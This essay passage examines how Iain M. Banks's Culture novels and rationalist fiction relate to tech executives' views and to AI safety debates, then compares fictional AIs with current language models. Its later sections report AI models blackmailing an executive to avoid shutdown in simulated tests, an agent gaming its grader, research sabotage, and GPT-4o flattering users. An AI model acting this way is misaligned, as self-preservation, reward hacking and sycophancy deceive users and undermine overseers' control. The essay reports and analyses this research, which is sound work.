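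Soares borrowed ideas about alien biology from Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* but disagreed with it about how civilisations would treat each other. He expected many aliens to be as strange as the story's crystalline Babyeaters, or its Superhappies with their combined brains and genes. But he did not expect advanced civilisations to fight, because bargaining would get both sides more of what they wanted. He imagined ant-people who would gladly murder humans and lay eggs in the corpses, and who hold back only because humans are well defended. He thought we should trade with them and be fond of them anyway. If they threatened a weaker species, he thought we should buy that species' safety rather than go to war. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans end up destroying a star and fifteen billion of their own people. The difference comes mainly from Soares's assumption that humans would have a superintelligence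 on their side and so be as advanced as anyone they met, whereas Yudkowsky's humans have no such help.

He also treated our enjoyment of fiction as a clue to what we value. Readers love stories about meeting aliens, and he took this as a fallible sign that a universe shared with other species would be better than one with only us in it. The clue isn't very reliable, since readers also enjoy murder mysteries without wanting more murders. Soares based his forecasts on arguments about evolution and AI training rather than on fiction, and gave rough probabilities that he described as off the cuff.

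More recent writers on LessWrong have used the stories as warnings. Pressman drew on *Friendship Is Optimal* in 2025 to describe the fear of being outclassed by kind machines. That same year, Boris the Brave argued that people too readily call the Culture a utopia because they long for immortality, teleportation and drug glands. He considers these attractions superficial and thinks they hide the humans' lack of influence. It is fair to ask anyone who praises the Culture whether they would still want it without them.

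### Influence or taste?

People often cite a book to explain a view they already hold. Better evidence that the book guided them would be a decision they probably wouldn't have made without it. The case would be stronger if they read the book before forming their plan, if the plan copied a detail they could hardly have found elsewhere, and if they followed the book when doing so was inconvenient. Liking a book is much weaker evidence. Boucher and McAvan report that Musk also recommends Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a favourite of free-market libertarians. He could hardly use both Heinlein and Banks as a plan for the economy, though he can enjoy both.

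Of the people who cite these works, Musk is the most likely to have been really influenced by them. In the Culture novels, a neural lace is a mesh that grows through a person's brain and connects it to machines. Musk used Banks's term in 2016 when he argued that people needed such a device, because AI would otherwise leave us so far behind that we would be like house cats. In the same year he helped to found Neuralink, which makes brain implants. The novels give little support for his hope that a neural lace would prevent this, since the Culture's people are already far behind its Minds and the lace doesn't bring them anywhere near a Mind's level. Scientists had also been working on brain implants for decades, so Musk might have started the company without reading Banks.

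| Person | Best sign of influence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | He used Banks's name for a brain implant and then helped to found a company that makes implants | Earlier research on implants, and his fear of being outclassed by AI |
| Hassabis | He calls the books formative | An early interest in games and the brain, which could have led him to AI anyway |
| Amodei | He uses a novel to explain why good values win | He may have believed this already and chosen the novel as an example |
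| Yudkowsky | He defined his own proposal partly against the Minds | He had separate reasons for wanting an AI that is not a person |
| Zuckerberg | He chose a Culture novel for his public reading list | He wanted a change from social science |
| Bezos | His company tried to film a Culture novel | He liked the book, and Amazon needed television series |

Hassabis's word "formative" deserves some weight, since he knows his own development best. But people are not very good at identifying what shaped them, and he has not named a decision at DeepMind that he would have made differently without Banks.

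Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture novels provide ready-made images that technology leaders can use to present their plans attractively and to justify them. They do not think these leaders are simply trying to turn fiction into fact. Timothy Cross, a commentator they quote, allows that the books may be just light bedtime reading. But he suspects that they reassure people who have doubts about AI, because in the Culture AI has fulfilled its promise and its dangers have been avoided.

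Mentioning the Culture could plausibly make people trust an AI company more, and that would matter even if no executive had ever changed a plan because of Banks. When a company says "we are building something like the Culture", its audience can imagine the result without asking how the company will get there. To test the idea, researchers could describe the same AI project to two groups, mention the Culture to only one, and compare how much each group trusted the company. Examples of executives praising Banks can't settle the question, however many there are, because they don't show how the references affected listeners.

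### Fiction as a route to worrying about AI

Some critics say that stories have influenced people who fear AI much more than people who build it. One LessWrong commenter, who credited the idea partly to Pressman, claimed that a large number of people worried about an AI catastrophe had come to the subject through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and *Friendship Is Optimal*. He added that much of the writing on the subject reads like good fan fiction, and concluded that the whole case for doom depended on fictional stories.

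Another member replied that this seemed clearly false. A third, who does expect disaster, had avoided reading *Methods of Rationality* for this reason, and read little fiction. The commenter then accepted that researchers might not rely on stories, but still worried that many non-experts on the forum did so without realising it.

Some evidence supports the first part of what he said. In Scott Alexander's early surveys of LessWrong members, a sizeable minority said they had found the site through *Methods of Rationality*. But those answers cover only how people found the site, and the novel is mostly about reasoning, not AI. If a fifth of members came through the novel, and 60% of both that group and the rest were worried about AI, the novel would have brought in readers without making them any more worried than other members. A useful survey would ask people when they first became concerned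 about AI, what they had read by then, and what they had believed before.

Fiction may still have increased the number of people worried about AI, because someone who came for a Harry Potter story could stay to read Yudkowsky's essays on the subject and be persuaded by those. Iceman hoped his own story would work similarly. A story can lead someone to an argument without making the argument better or worse, just as the many astronomers who first became interested in space through *Star Trek* don't make less accurate measurements because of it.

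The commenter's weaker worry is harder to dismiss. Someone who has read a vivid story about CelestAI may think a similar scenario likely because it comes to mind easily, and may not notice where the impression came from. The same could happen to an executive who has read ten novels about kindly Minds. But stories from one forum can't account for everyone who is alarmed about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, began warning publicly of catastrophe in 2023, and both said the rapid progress of real systems had changed their minds.

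## Whether technology leaders misread Banks

Critics of technology executives complain that these executives admire Banks without understanding him. Several of his most prominent fans are among the richest people alive, while Banks was a socialist who imagined a society where nobody owns the machines that produce everything.

### The charge

In *The tech billionaires are missing the point of their favorite sci-fi series* (2025), Constance Grady of Vox calls Banks "an odd choice for a bunch of tech billionaires" because he openly hated the super-rich. She adds that Musk declared himself a utopian anarchist in 2018, the same year he was criticised for union-busting. Grady also claims that Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg share a favourite author, but this is too strong for Zuckerberg, who only put one Culture novel on a reading list. Díez makes a similar charge of misreading in *La ciencia ficción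 que leyeron (y malinterpretaron) los tecnoligarcas* (2026), and says that how these magnates interpret their favourite novels now affects everyone's lives.

Banks would probably have agreed with Grady. He told Roberts that he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and asked whether its supporters had looked at the world, with all its problems, and concluded that it needed "a bit more selfishness". He described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons".

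Tobias Carroll writes in Literary Hub that calling Musk a "bad fan" of Banks may be the kindest interpretation. He takes the term from the television critic Emily Nussbaum, who used it for viewers who cheered for Archie Bunker, the bigot the sitcom *All in the Family* was meant to mock. The label doesn't quite fit Musk, because he sides with the Culture, as Banks did. Banks, asked by Roberts how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, answered "Probably too much" and added, "La Culture: c'est moi."

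A bad fan of Banks, in Nussbaum's sense, would admire someone like Joiler Veppers, the villain of *Surface Detail* and the richest man in his civilisation. Veppers secretly houses the computers that run many of the virtual hells, and he murders a woman he legally owns. A Culture warship brings her home to take revenge. Musk recommended the novel in a 2019 post, listed in Boucher and McAvan's references, but he didn't say there what he thought of Veppers.

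Hypocrisy is also different from misreading, since someone can understand that the Culture has no bosses and still fight a union at his own factory. To show that an executive has misread Banks, a critic needs to find something the executive said about the books that is wrong or leaves out something essential. Bezos may have made such a statement in 2018, when he said of the Culture, "We're not quite at that level technologically," and added that there was a lot of work to do first (quoted by Schiller in *The Culture War*). He was treating the distance between us and the Culture as an engineering problem, while Banks thought human aggression and xenophobia were a bigger obstacle. But Bezos was answering an interview question, and he might have said more if anyone had asked him about property.

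### Are the novels a warning?

The science fiction writer Charles Stross made a wider complaint in *Scientific American* in 2023, which Boucher and McAvan quote. He argued that Silicon Valley's billionaires had mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. He repeated a joke in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company then proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross thought the joke described Silicon Valley worryingly well.

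The joke fits some cases. Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) coined the word "metaverse" for a virtual world where people escape from a wrecked America run by corporations. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and spent billions of dollars trying to build one. In The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025), Sam Freedman says he thinks technology leaders make nearly the reverse mistake with such novels. According to the passage that Boucher and McAvan quote, these leaders notice that the settings are grim and take them as prophecies of a world they must try to escape.

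Neither account fits the Culture, which Banks called his secular heaven. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, accepts this, and says the Culture is the luxurious utopia that Musk wants people to believe he is building. But Walter thinks Musk's class and money prevent him from seeing something else in the novels. A reader's class and money are weak evidence that he has misunderstood a book, since Friedrich Engels was a partner in a cotton firm and still understood Marx.

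In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore asks the better question of how robot overlords got so much power and who gave it to them, which stories about them usually skip. Executives who praise the Culture seldom discuss this. Banks hardly discussed it either, so they could read all ten books attentively without finding an answer.

### Boucher and McAvan's argument

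Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, have made the most detailed case that technology leaders misread Banks. Banks meant to criticise hierarchy and prejudice, but they believe he also treated his own utopia with irony, since the Culture turns overbearing as soon as it feels threatened. The novels therefore hold utopia and its criticism "in suspension" and leave readers to decide between them. Horza and Ziller, for example, are both intelligent characters who make serious objections to life in the Culture.

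According to Boucher and McAvan, technology leaders embrace the utopia in Banks's novels but ignore the criticism, reading the books as blueprints or as adventure stories about secret agents.

Boucher and McAvan say this reading appeals because AI companies expect people to lose their jobs before abundance arrives. The people who lose their jobs may never see that abundance, and the Culture makes the distant benefit easy to picture. This use of fiction is what the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson called an imaginary solution to a real conflict.

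Special Circumstances then supplies an excuse for doing harm now to achieve good later. Boucher and McAvan compare it to the "state of exception" described by Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt held that the real ruler is whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. In the novels, Special Circumstances makes that decision for itself. An executive who thought of himself the same way could see the damage his company does today as regrettable but necessary.

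The first step of this argument is only partly right. The Culture's critics do get many of the best speeches, but Banks said he had bent over backwards to present the opposing view in *Consider Phlebas*, and he never pretended to be neutral about who was right. Boucher and McAvan themselves concede that characters such as Horza and Zakalwe defeat their own purposes, which leaves the Culture as the only kindly alternative. A reader who admires the Culture hasn't necessarily misread the books.

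Boucher and McAvan also misread Banks in places. They call Horza a defector from the Culture, although he never belonged to it. They say a marshal fires the shot that kills the emperor of Azad, but the emperor fires it himself. Their more important mistake is to say that Contact prepares other civilisations to join the Culture and tries to push hostile ones back to simpler technology. Banks wrote that the Culture generally does not encourage immigration, and that Contact tries not to turn other societies into small copies of the Culture. This mistake makes Special Circumstances look more like an instrument of conquest than it is in the novels.

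The table separates what they document from what they infer.

| Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|
| Several executives have praised the novels | They overlook the novels' criticism of the Culture |
| Musk's family office is named Excession | Musk sees himself as a superior being who manipulates others for a goal only he can see |
| OpenAI's charter describes AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Special Circumstances helps AI leaders to excuse the harm this would do |
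| The blogger Curtis Yarvin wants a sovereign to replace democracy | Technology leaders read Banks in Yarvin's spirit |

The claim about Special Circumstances is the most original part of the article and has the least support. Boucher and McAvan quote no executive who mentions Special Circumstances to defend a decision, and nothing they quote from Yarvin mentions Banks. People have long excused present harm with promises of future good, so an executive could reason this way without having read Banks. If executives who admire Banks defended job losses in these terms more often than those who had never read him, that might be evidence that the books made a difference.

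The company name is even weaker evidence. The title of *Excession* refers to an object that nobody understands and that eventually goes away. Musk may identify with it, or he may just like the word.

Boucher and McAvan end by blaming the novels, which they say libertarian billionaires can use for their own ends because the books present machine minds as equal or superior to humans. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that technology leaders misread Banks. If the books do recommend that kindly machines run everything, executives who like the idea have understood them well enough, and the critics' disagreement is with Banks.

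### A liberal utopia

Another explanation is that the executives are not misreading Banks. Alan Jacobs argued in The New Atlantis in 2009 that the Culture's philosophy is liberalism, "writ not just large but as large as possible". He means liberalism in the broad sense, the belief that people should be free to decide for themselves how to live. Culture citizens choose their homes, moods, sex and usually the time of their death, and Banks wrote in his 1994 essay that we make our own meanings, "whether we like it or not".

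Jacobs thinks the Culture is also liberal abroad, but more aggressively. He compares its foreign policy to that of George W. Bush, who wanted to spread American democracy, by force if necessary. Banks loathed Bush, but Jacobs sees no contradiction, because Banks trusted the Minds to do well what he thought Bush did badly.

Jacobs then compares Special Circumstances to the closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". Omelas is a perfect city, but its happiness depends on keeping one child locked up in misery. The comparison is unfair in one respect. Banks told Roberts that there are no downtrodden masses whose labour supports the Culture. If every other society in the galaxy became happy tomorrow, the Culture would be just as rich and would lose only the sense of purpose its people get from helping.

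Like Boucher and McAvan, Jacobs notices a gap between Banks's warm remarks about the Culture and the cruelty in his plots. He gives a more ordinary reason for some of that gap, which is that nobody can write a novel about nice people who instantly get whatever they want.

In November 2026 the critic Paul Graham Raven began a project for the *Ancillary Review of Books* to reread all of Banks's science fiction with Jacobs's essay as a guide. In *cultural critique commencing*, Raven says he had wondered for years how openly left-wing fans and free-market technology owners could both hold up the Culture as an example, and that he found the answer in Jacobs's essay. He concludes that both groups are much closer to the liberal centre, and so to each other, than they would like to believe.

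Raven sets Banks's own politics aside and intends to judge the Culture by what is on the page. This avoids a weakness in much of the journalism on the subject, which treats Banks's socialism as proof of what his novels mean. If Raven is right, the executives have recognised something that is in the novels, and the accusation of misreading applies instead to some of Banks's left-wing fans, who have had to ignore a good deal to claim the Culture for themselves.

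Raven's theory explains why both groups like the same freedoms, but it doesn't account as well for ownership. Liberals have usually defended private property, independent courts and legal limits on the powerful, and the Culture has none of these. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 1* calls it "blatantly a society a Marxist would love", and says it isn't quite Marxist mainly because work there has changed so much that large parts of Marx no longer apply. Left-wing readers who admire a society without owners are therefore also responding to what is in the text. Raven has only just started, so he may have an answer.

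### Everyone can supply their own route

Schiller has a simpler explanation for the Culture's mixed following. Banks described the society without explaining how to reach it, so a socialist can suppose that revolution leads there, a libertarian can suppose that free markets do, and a billionaire can imagine guiding the world there himself. Schiller adds that billionaires already live rather like Culture citizens, with employees in place of Minds. They may also see the Culture, with its wars and secret service, as a more advanced version of their own country.

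Readers can even come to the Culture through ideas that aren't political. Heath first heard of the series from a friend who compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. Any breed let loose there turns into the same kind of dog within a few generations, and the friend thought all civilisations would similarly drift towards the Culture.

Schiller's account fits what the admirers say better than Raven's does. They largely agree that life in the Culture would be good but disagree about how to get there.

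The best defence of the executives relies on the novels' lack of a route to the Culture. In *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, replies to a newspaper article that accused Musk of misunderstanding Banks. It points out that Marx expected communism to arrive only after capitalism had become enormously productive. Entrepreneurs such as Musk and Bezos make capitalism more productive, so on Marx's reasoning they are bringing the Culture closer, whatever they think of trade unions.

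This is a fair summary of half of Marx's argument. He also expected that the owners would not give up their factories willingly, so the workers would have to take them. A Marxist could accept everything the Institute says about Musk and Bezos and conclude that people should let the two men finish building the robots before confiscating the machines.

Banks gives the defence some support. If he was right that life in space would eventually make settlers socialist, a private rocket company such as SpaceX could unintentionally begin the process, and would then lose control of its settlements. In 2010 he told Roberts that we might "stumble our way blindly, unthinkingly into utopia" through ordinary progress, possibly helped by AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". That is closer to the AI industry's hopes than its critics usually admit. But he called this muddling through, and gave company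 owners no credit for it.

The Institute doubts that scarcity could end completely, because some goods are valuable only when other people don't have them. Some scarcity remains in the Culture too, where more people want to attend Ziller's concert on Masaq' than can get in.

### Ferguson's attack on Banks

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks Musk understood Banks but was wrong to believe him. *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that his ideas about the impact of AI came from Banks. Musk predicted that money would become unnecessary because robots would produce more than anyone could consume. Work would be optional, like growing vegetables when you could buy them at a shop.

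This is a good account of how Banks thought work would feel in a society without want. It strengthens the case that Banks influenced Musk, and it shows that Musk has understood at least the part of the books about abundance. As in his earlier remarks, he doesn't say who would own the robots.

Ferguson argues that Banks's universe assumes that AI creates limitless material wealth, that its priorities match those of many humanlike species, that intergalactic travel is possible, and that the universe contains many civilisations. He thinks the first two are very unlikely and the last two would probably require breaking the laws of physics.

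The last two assumptions hardly matter to Musk's forecast, since robots could do all the work on Earth even if nobody left it or met an alien. Ferguson also overstates what Banks's future requires, because the Culture stays almost entirely within one galaxy. The first two assumptions do matter, and either could fail without the other. AI might produce great wealth but leave most of it with a few owners, or it might have no interest in human beings at all, however much wealth it produces. Anyone who uses Banks's novels to forecast the future has to find support for both assumptions elsewhere.

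In *The Fatal Allure of Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Elbein (2025) describes how people who have read a lot of science fiction picture space elevators and warp drives so clearly that these inventions seem real, even though some may be impossible. He warns that powerful men may be chasing mirages. This describes Musk's use of Banks better than the Torment Nexus joke does, because Musk seems to treat something Banks assumed as a prediction.

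Ferguson dislikes the novels as literature too. He finds the contrast between the sexy, tolerant Culture and its "Space Nazi adversaries" cartoonish. He overlooks the Chelgrians, whom the Culture badly wronged, and doesn't mention that *Consider Phlebas* follows a man fighting against the Culture. But Ferguson, a conservative with no wish to flatter Musk or Banks, also reads the novels as straightforward praise of the Culture, so admirers in Silicon Valley needn't have a special motive for reading them that way.

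### Do the books point to one ideology?

Some critics believe that the AI industry and the people who worry about AI share a single ideology, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named TESCREAL in a 2024 paper. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Boucher and McAvan adopt the idea and treat the taste for Banks as one expression of that ideology.

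Boucher and McAvan use arithmetic to illustrate what alarms them about the ideology. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^58 digital lives. The roughly 10^10 people alive in the middle of this century would make up one part in 10^48 of that total. Boucher and McAvan conclude that the ideology has genocidal implications.

The fraction alone doesn't show this. People who make up a small share of a large total can each matter as much as anyone else. The danger comes from adding up possible lives and comparing the totals. Raising the chance of Bostrom's future by one part in 10^47 would then be worth 10^11 lives, ten times as many as everybody on Earth. A person who accepted this way of deciding could justify almost anything, but many longtermists reject it, for example because they think people have rights that no total can override.

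The Culture does not reason this way, since it leaves alone planets it could turn into homes for far more people. CelestAI, which turns one galaxy after another into computers, comes much closer to the view Boucher and McAvan describe, and many readers find her horrifying. The table compares the Culture with each of the seven movements, described in their broadest form.

| Movement | Central hope | Does the Culture share it? |
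|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | To improve human bodies and minds with technology | Yes, with altered genes and drug glands |
| Extropianism | To overcome natural limits, including death | Mostly not, since most citizens choose to die |
| Singularitarianism | That self-improving AI will transform the world quickly | Partly. AIs design other AIs, but daily life has been stable for a very long time |
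| Cosmism | To spread through the universe and remake it | No. It occupies a small part of one galaxy |
| Rationalism | To reason better, and to keep AI safe by doing so | Partly. Its language encourages clear thought, but nobody controls the Minds |
| Effective altruism | To use evidence to do the most good | Partly. It defends its interventions with statistics |
| Longtermism | To give great weight to people in the far future | Not in the form critics attack, since it has far fewer people than it could support |

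Boucher and McAvan regard effective altruism and longtermism as the core of the ideology. The Culture shares only some of effective altruism and little of longtermism, so the novels would be an odd guide for someone who believed in all seven parts of the ideology.

The best evidence for the thesis from fiction is that the same few books keep coming up. Musk, Hassabis, Amodei and Yudkowsky have all written or spoken about the Culture, although they disagree about much else. But the books are also popular with people who share none of these beliefs. Suppose 60% of people who hold the ideology like Banks, as do 40% of other science fiction readers in the technology industry. If a reader had a 25% chance of holding it, learning that he likes Banks would raise that chance only to 33%.

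The admirers' politics also differ. Musk calls himself an anarchist of Banks's kind, Amodei doubts that AI could plan an economy well, and the reviewer at Eruditorum Press enjoys the novels as a Marxist would. Rationalist fiction doesn't connect the groups either. Soares and others on LessWrong use *Three Worlds Collide* and *Friendship Is Optimal* in their arguments, but the heads of AI companies rarely mention them. If everyone involved had absorbed one ideology partly through stories, the stories from that ideology's own community should have spread more widely.

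Yudkowsky's criticism of the Culture is harder to classify. It shows that he doesn't treat Banks as a guide, and he has spent much of his career arguing against the rush to build superintelligence, which several of Banks's other admirers have joined. But one of his complaints is in effect that the Culture isn't transhumanist enough, because its people choose to die and never grow into Minds. Gebru and Torres could reasonably reply that he shares the ideology's hopes and disagrees with the companies about how to achieve them safely.

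Records of who founded, funded and joined the seven movements would be much better evidence of how much these groups have in common than their reading habits, which can't settle the question. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later did much to shape longtermism. A case built on such connections would be almost as strong even if nobody in the AI industry had ever read Banks.

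## How the fictional machines compare with AI systems now

In November 2023 Iceman withdrew *Friendship Is Optimal* as a forecast, in a post called *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. He argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work "nothing like" CelestAI. In the story, Hanna writes a goal by hand, and CelestAI maximises it and rewrites its own code to do so better. Language models instead pick up human values from text and have no utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome so that a machine can aim for the highest-scoring one.

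A laboratory first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. The laboratory then trains it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Engineers do not write the model's goals in code at either stage.

In comments on LessWrong, Iceman also attacked the theory behind his story. Yudkowsky's institute had expected that an AI would improve itself explosively once it could work on its own design, and that it might behave well only until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. Iceman saw no sign of either in modern systems. He wanted the forum to adopt the computer security norm that nobody has to believe in a weakness until somebody demonstrates an attack. One reader replied that cryptographers were already preparing for quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration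 was factoring 15. Another said Iceman had given up on the prediction too early, because an explosion could start only when AI could develop its own software without close help from a skilled programmer, which it could not yet do.

In November 2025 Pressman called the retraction premature. He didn't explain why there, but later in the essay he gave relevant reasons and several points in Iceman's favour. For example, he thinks models trained on the same world come to represent it in similar ways, so he doubts that the first general AIs will be as alien as Yudkowsky feared.

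A developer can combine a model that understands the world with a planner that searches many steps ahead, and can give the planner any goal, including a stupid one. A planner that looks far enough ahead has reason to protect its goal from change and to avoid being switched off, because either would ruin the later steps of its plan. If it simply pursues reward, tampering with the reward may also be easier than doing the task. In Pressman's experiments, an agent learned to repeat the word "yes" because this made the model that graded it answer "yes" too. He finds it hopeful that such cheating appears early, since developers have to deal with it before they can build anything very capable.

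### What has changed since the retraction

Iceman's account of where a model's values come from has held up better than his doubts about self-improvement. By the end of 2026, language models work as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision, and help with AI research. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a LessWrong page, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude writes training documents and conversations and ranks possible answers, and that the company can use all of this to train later versions. This is a step towards the Culture, where Minds design other Minds. CelestAI goes much further and rewrites itself without asking anyone, while Anthropic's staff still decide what goes into training and what to release. But AI now does so much more of the work that the lack of an intelligence explosion by 2023 is weak evidence about what comes next.

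There is some support for the idea that models learn values from text. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that pretraining encodes human values in a model's internal representations, and that written principles then bring some of them out. Young develops this hypothesis in a simplified mathematical model. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* reports that language models showed hardly any of the alien traits its writer had expected, and lists a central utility function among those missing.

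Banks never explained why the Minds are so kind, but he supposed that AIs take after their makers. Language models learn from human writing, so in this respect they are more like Minds than like CelestAI. This is only partly reassuring, because that writing contains people's cruelty as well as their kindness.

Pressman's best support comes from the simulated tests in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers gave models a goal and access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. One wrote in its reasoning that its primary goal was to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that it therefore had to act. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published the tests.

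A language model can therefore reason like Pressman's planner when somebody gives it a goal and the means to pursue it, but it does so unreliably. CelestAI always takes the option with the highest expected score, whereas a language model may blackmail the executive in one run and accept the shutdown in the next.

### A one-line goal and a constitution

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes an experiment close to Hanna's method, in which researchers trained models with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, though longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Hanna's one-sentence goal is dangerous because CelestAI maximises it across the universe, whereas the model in the experiment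 used its principle only to judge possible answers and interpreted it using everything it had learned from human writing.

AI labs now publish long descriptions of the character they want a model to have. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting their weaknesses. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbid models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, and count selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering.

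CelestAI would fail both tests. It could hardly tell David that it had arranged Butterscotch's troubles to win him over, and it most often persuades people by leaving things out. Unlike Hanna's consent rule, which covers only the moment when someone says yes, the two companies' rules cover the whole conversation beforehand.

Both companies also want people to keep control. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and reach their own conclusions. During the current period of AI development, Claude may object or refuse to help, but it must not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing and correcting it. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue self-preservation or gather resources as ends in themselves.

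Few Minds would accept the terms that Anthropic's constitution sets for Claude, and a single Special Circumstances mission would break most of its rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites Gurgeh's victory over the emperor in *The Player of Games* as a sign that good values win. But a drone blackmails Gurgeh into playing, which the constitution would forbid Claude to do.

| | CelestAI | A Culture Mind | A leading language model in 2026 |
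|---|---|---|---|
| Where its values come from | One sentence by Hanna | Other AIs, which design its character within broad limits | Human writing, then training towards a written description |
| Manipulating people | Allowed, unless it meets a narrow definition of coercion | Routine in Special Circumstances | Against its developer's rules |
| Correction by people | Impossible once it controls the world | Only if the Mind agrees | Its developer can retrain or withdraw it |
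| Who designs its successor | It rewrites itself | Other AIs | People, with growing help from models |

A constitution controls a model less directly than Hanna's goal controls CelestAI, because it describes a character that training may or may not produce. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution gave different answers about their values when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. Even the finished Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. A model can evidently describe the character Claude should have without fully adopting it. Hanna has the opposite problem, because CelestAI follows her rules exactly and the rules are bad.

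### The model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, endorsed people's anger and doubts, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests and a trial with users looked good.

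OpenAI and Hanna made a similar mistake. A thumbs-up can reward a pleasant remark as well as good advice, just as Hanna's rule accepts a drunken "yes" as well as an informed one. Both machines got more approval in ways their makers hadn't intended.

Training made GPT-4o more likely to give flattering answers, but nothing suggests that it planned to win anyone over. CelestAI, by contrast, works out what will persuade each person, sometimes long in advance, and removes anyone who might build a rival. OpenAI was able to reverse its mistake within days because users noticed the flattery and complained publicly. People in Equestria seldom learn what CelestAI has done, and they can complain only to CelestAI.

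A popular model can still be hard to withdraw, even if it does nothing to prevent its withdrawal. OpenAI had already removed the flattering update from GPT-4o when it replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users protested, some of them grieving for a companion, that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Iceman defended artificial companions when a LessWrong writer asked whether AI partners were good for their users. He replied, "Compared to what alternative?" and said that many men were already suffering. Some readers of his story similarly prefer Equestria to the world they live in. The comparison is a reason not to take companions away from lonely people without offering something better, but it doesn't excuse a company for building companions that keep them lonely.

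### Stories as training text

Fiction can also affect AI directly, because developers train models on it. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an investigation by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. If a model learns from many stories in which AIs betray people, and its developer tells it that it is an AI, it might betray people too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raised the possibility and suggested filtering out text that predicts disaster. Others wanted to add stories about well-behaved AIs. The LessWrong page *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction* proposed a collection of them, and Aaron Silverbook announced five thousand AI-generated novels for the purpose in *Silicon Morality Plays*.

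*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of how training text about AI affects language models. The researchers trained small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied only the text about AI. For some models, they added millions of synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly in dangerous situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

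They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, based on the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, an AI must choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose badly. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

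| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

A model that guessed at random would choose badly half the time, so the rise in bad choices from 45% to 51% could reflect confusion as much as malice. The bad examples did clear damage only when they came at the end, while good examples had a large effect whether they came at the end or throughout. Part of that effect survived further training as an assistant. After that training, when both models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples throughout chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%.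 The model with bad examples throughout also ended up better than the ordinary one, which counts against deleting every dark story about AI.

This training text included passages of science fiction, but most of it took other forms, such as imitation news articles and research papers. The results were much weaker when Tice and colleagues used only stories. One set consisted of 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The researchers suggest that too much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply a story's lessons to a decision about being shut down. The successful documents also closely resembled the test questions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that this explained much of their effect. *Special Persona Training* reports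 "mildly positive" results from a related attempt, which used half a billion tokens of stories about angelic beings and an instruction telling the model that it was one of them.

Anthropic had more success with stories. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail in the company's tests. Nearly all its safety training had been ordinary chat, so they think that in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

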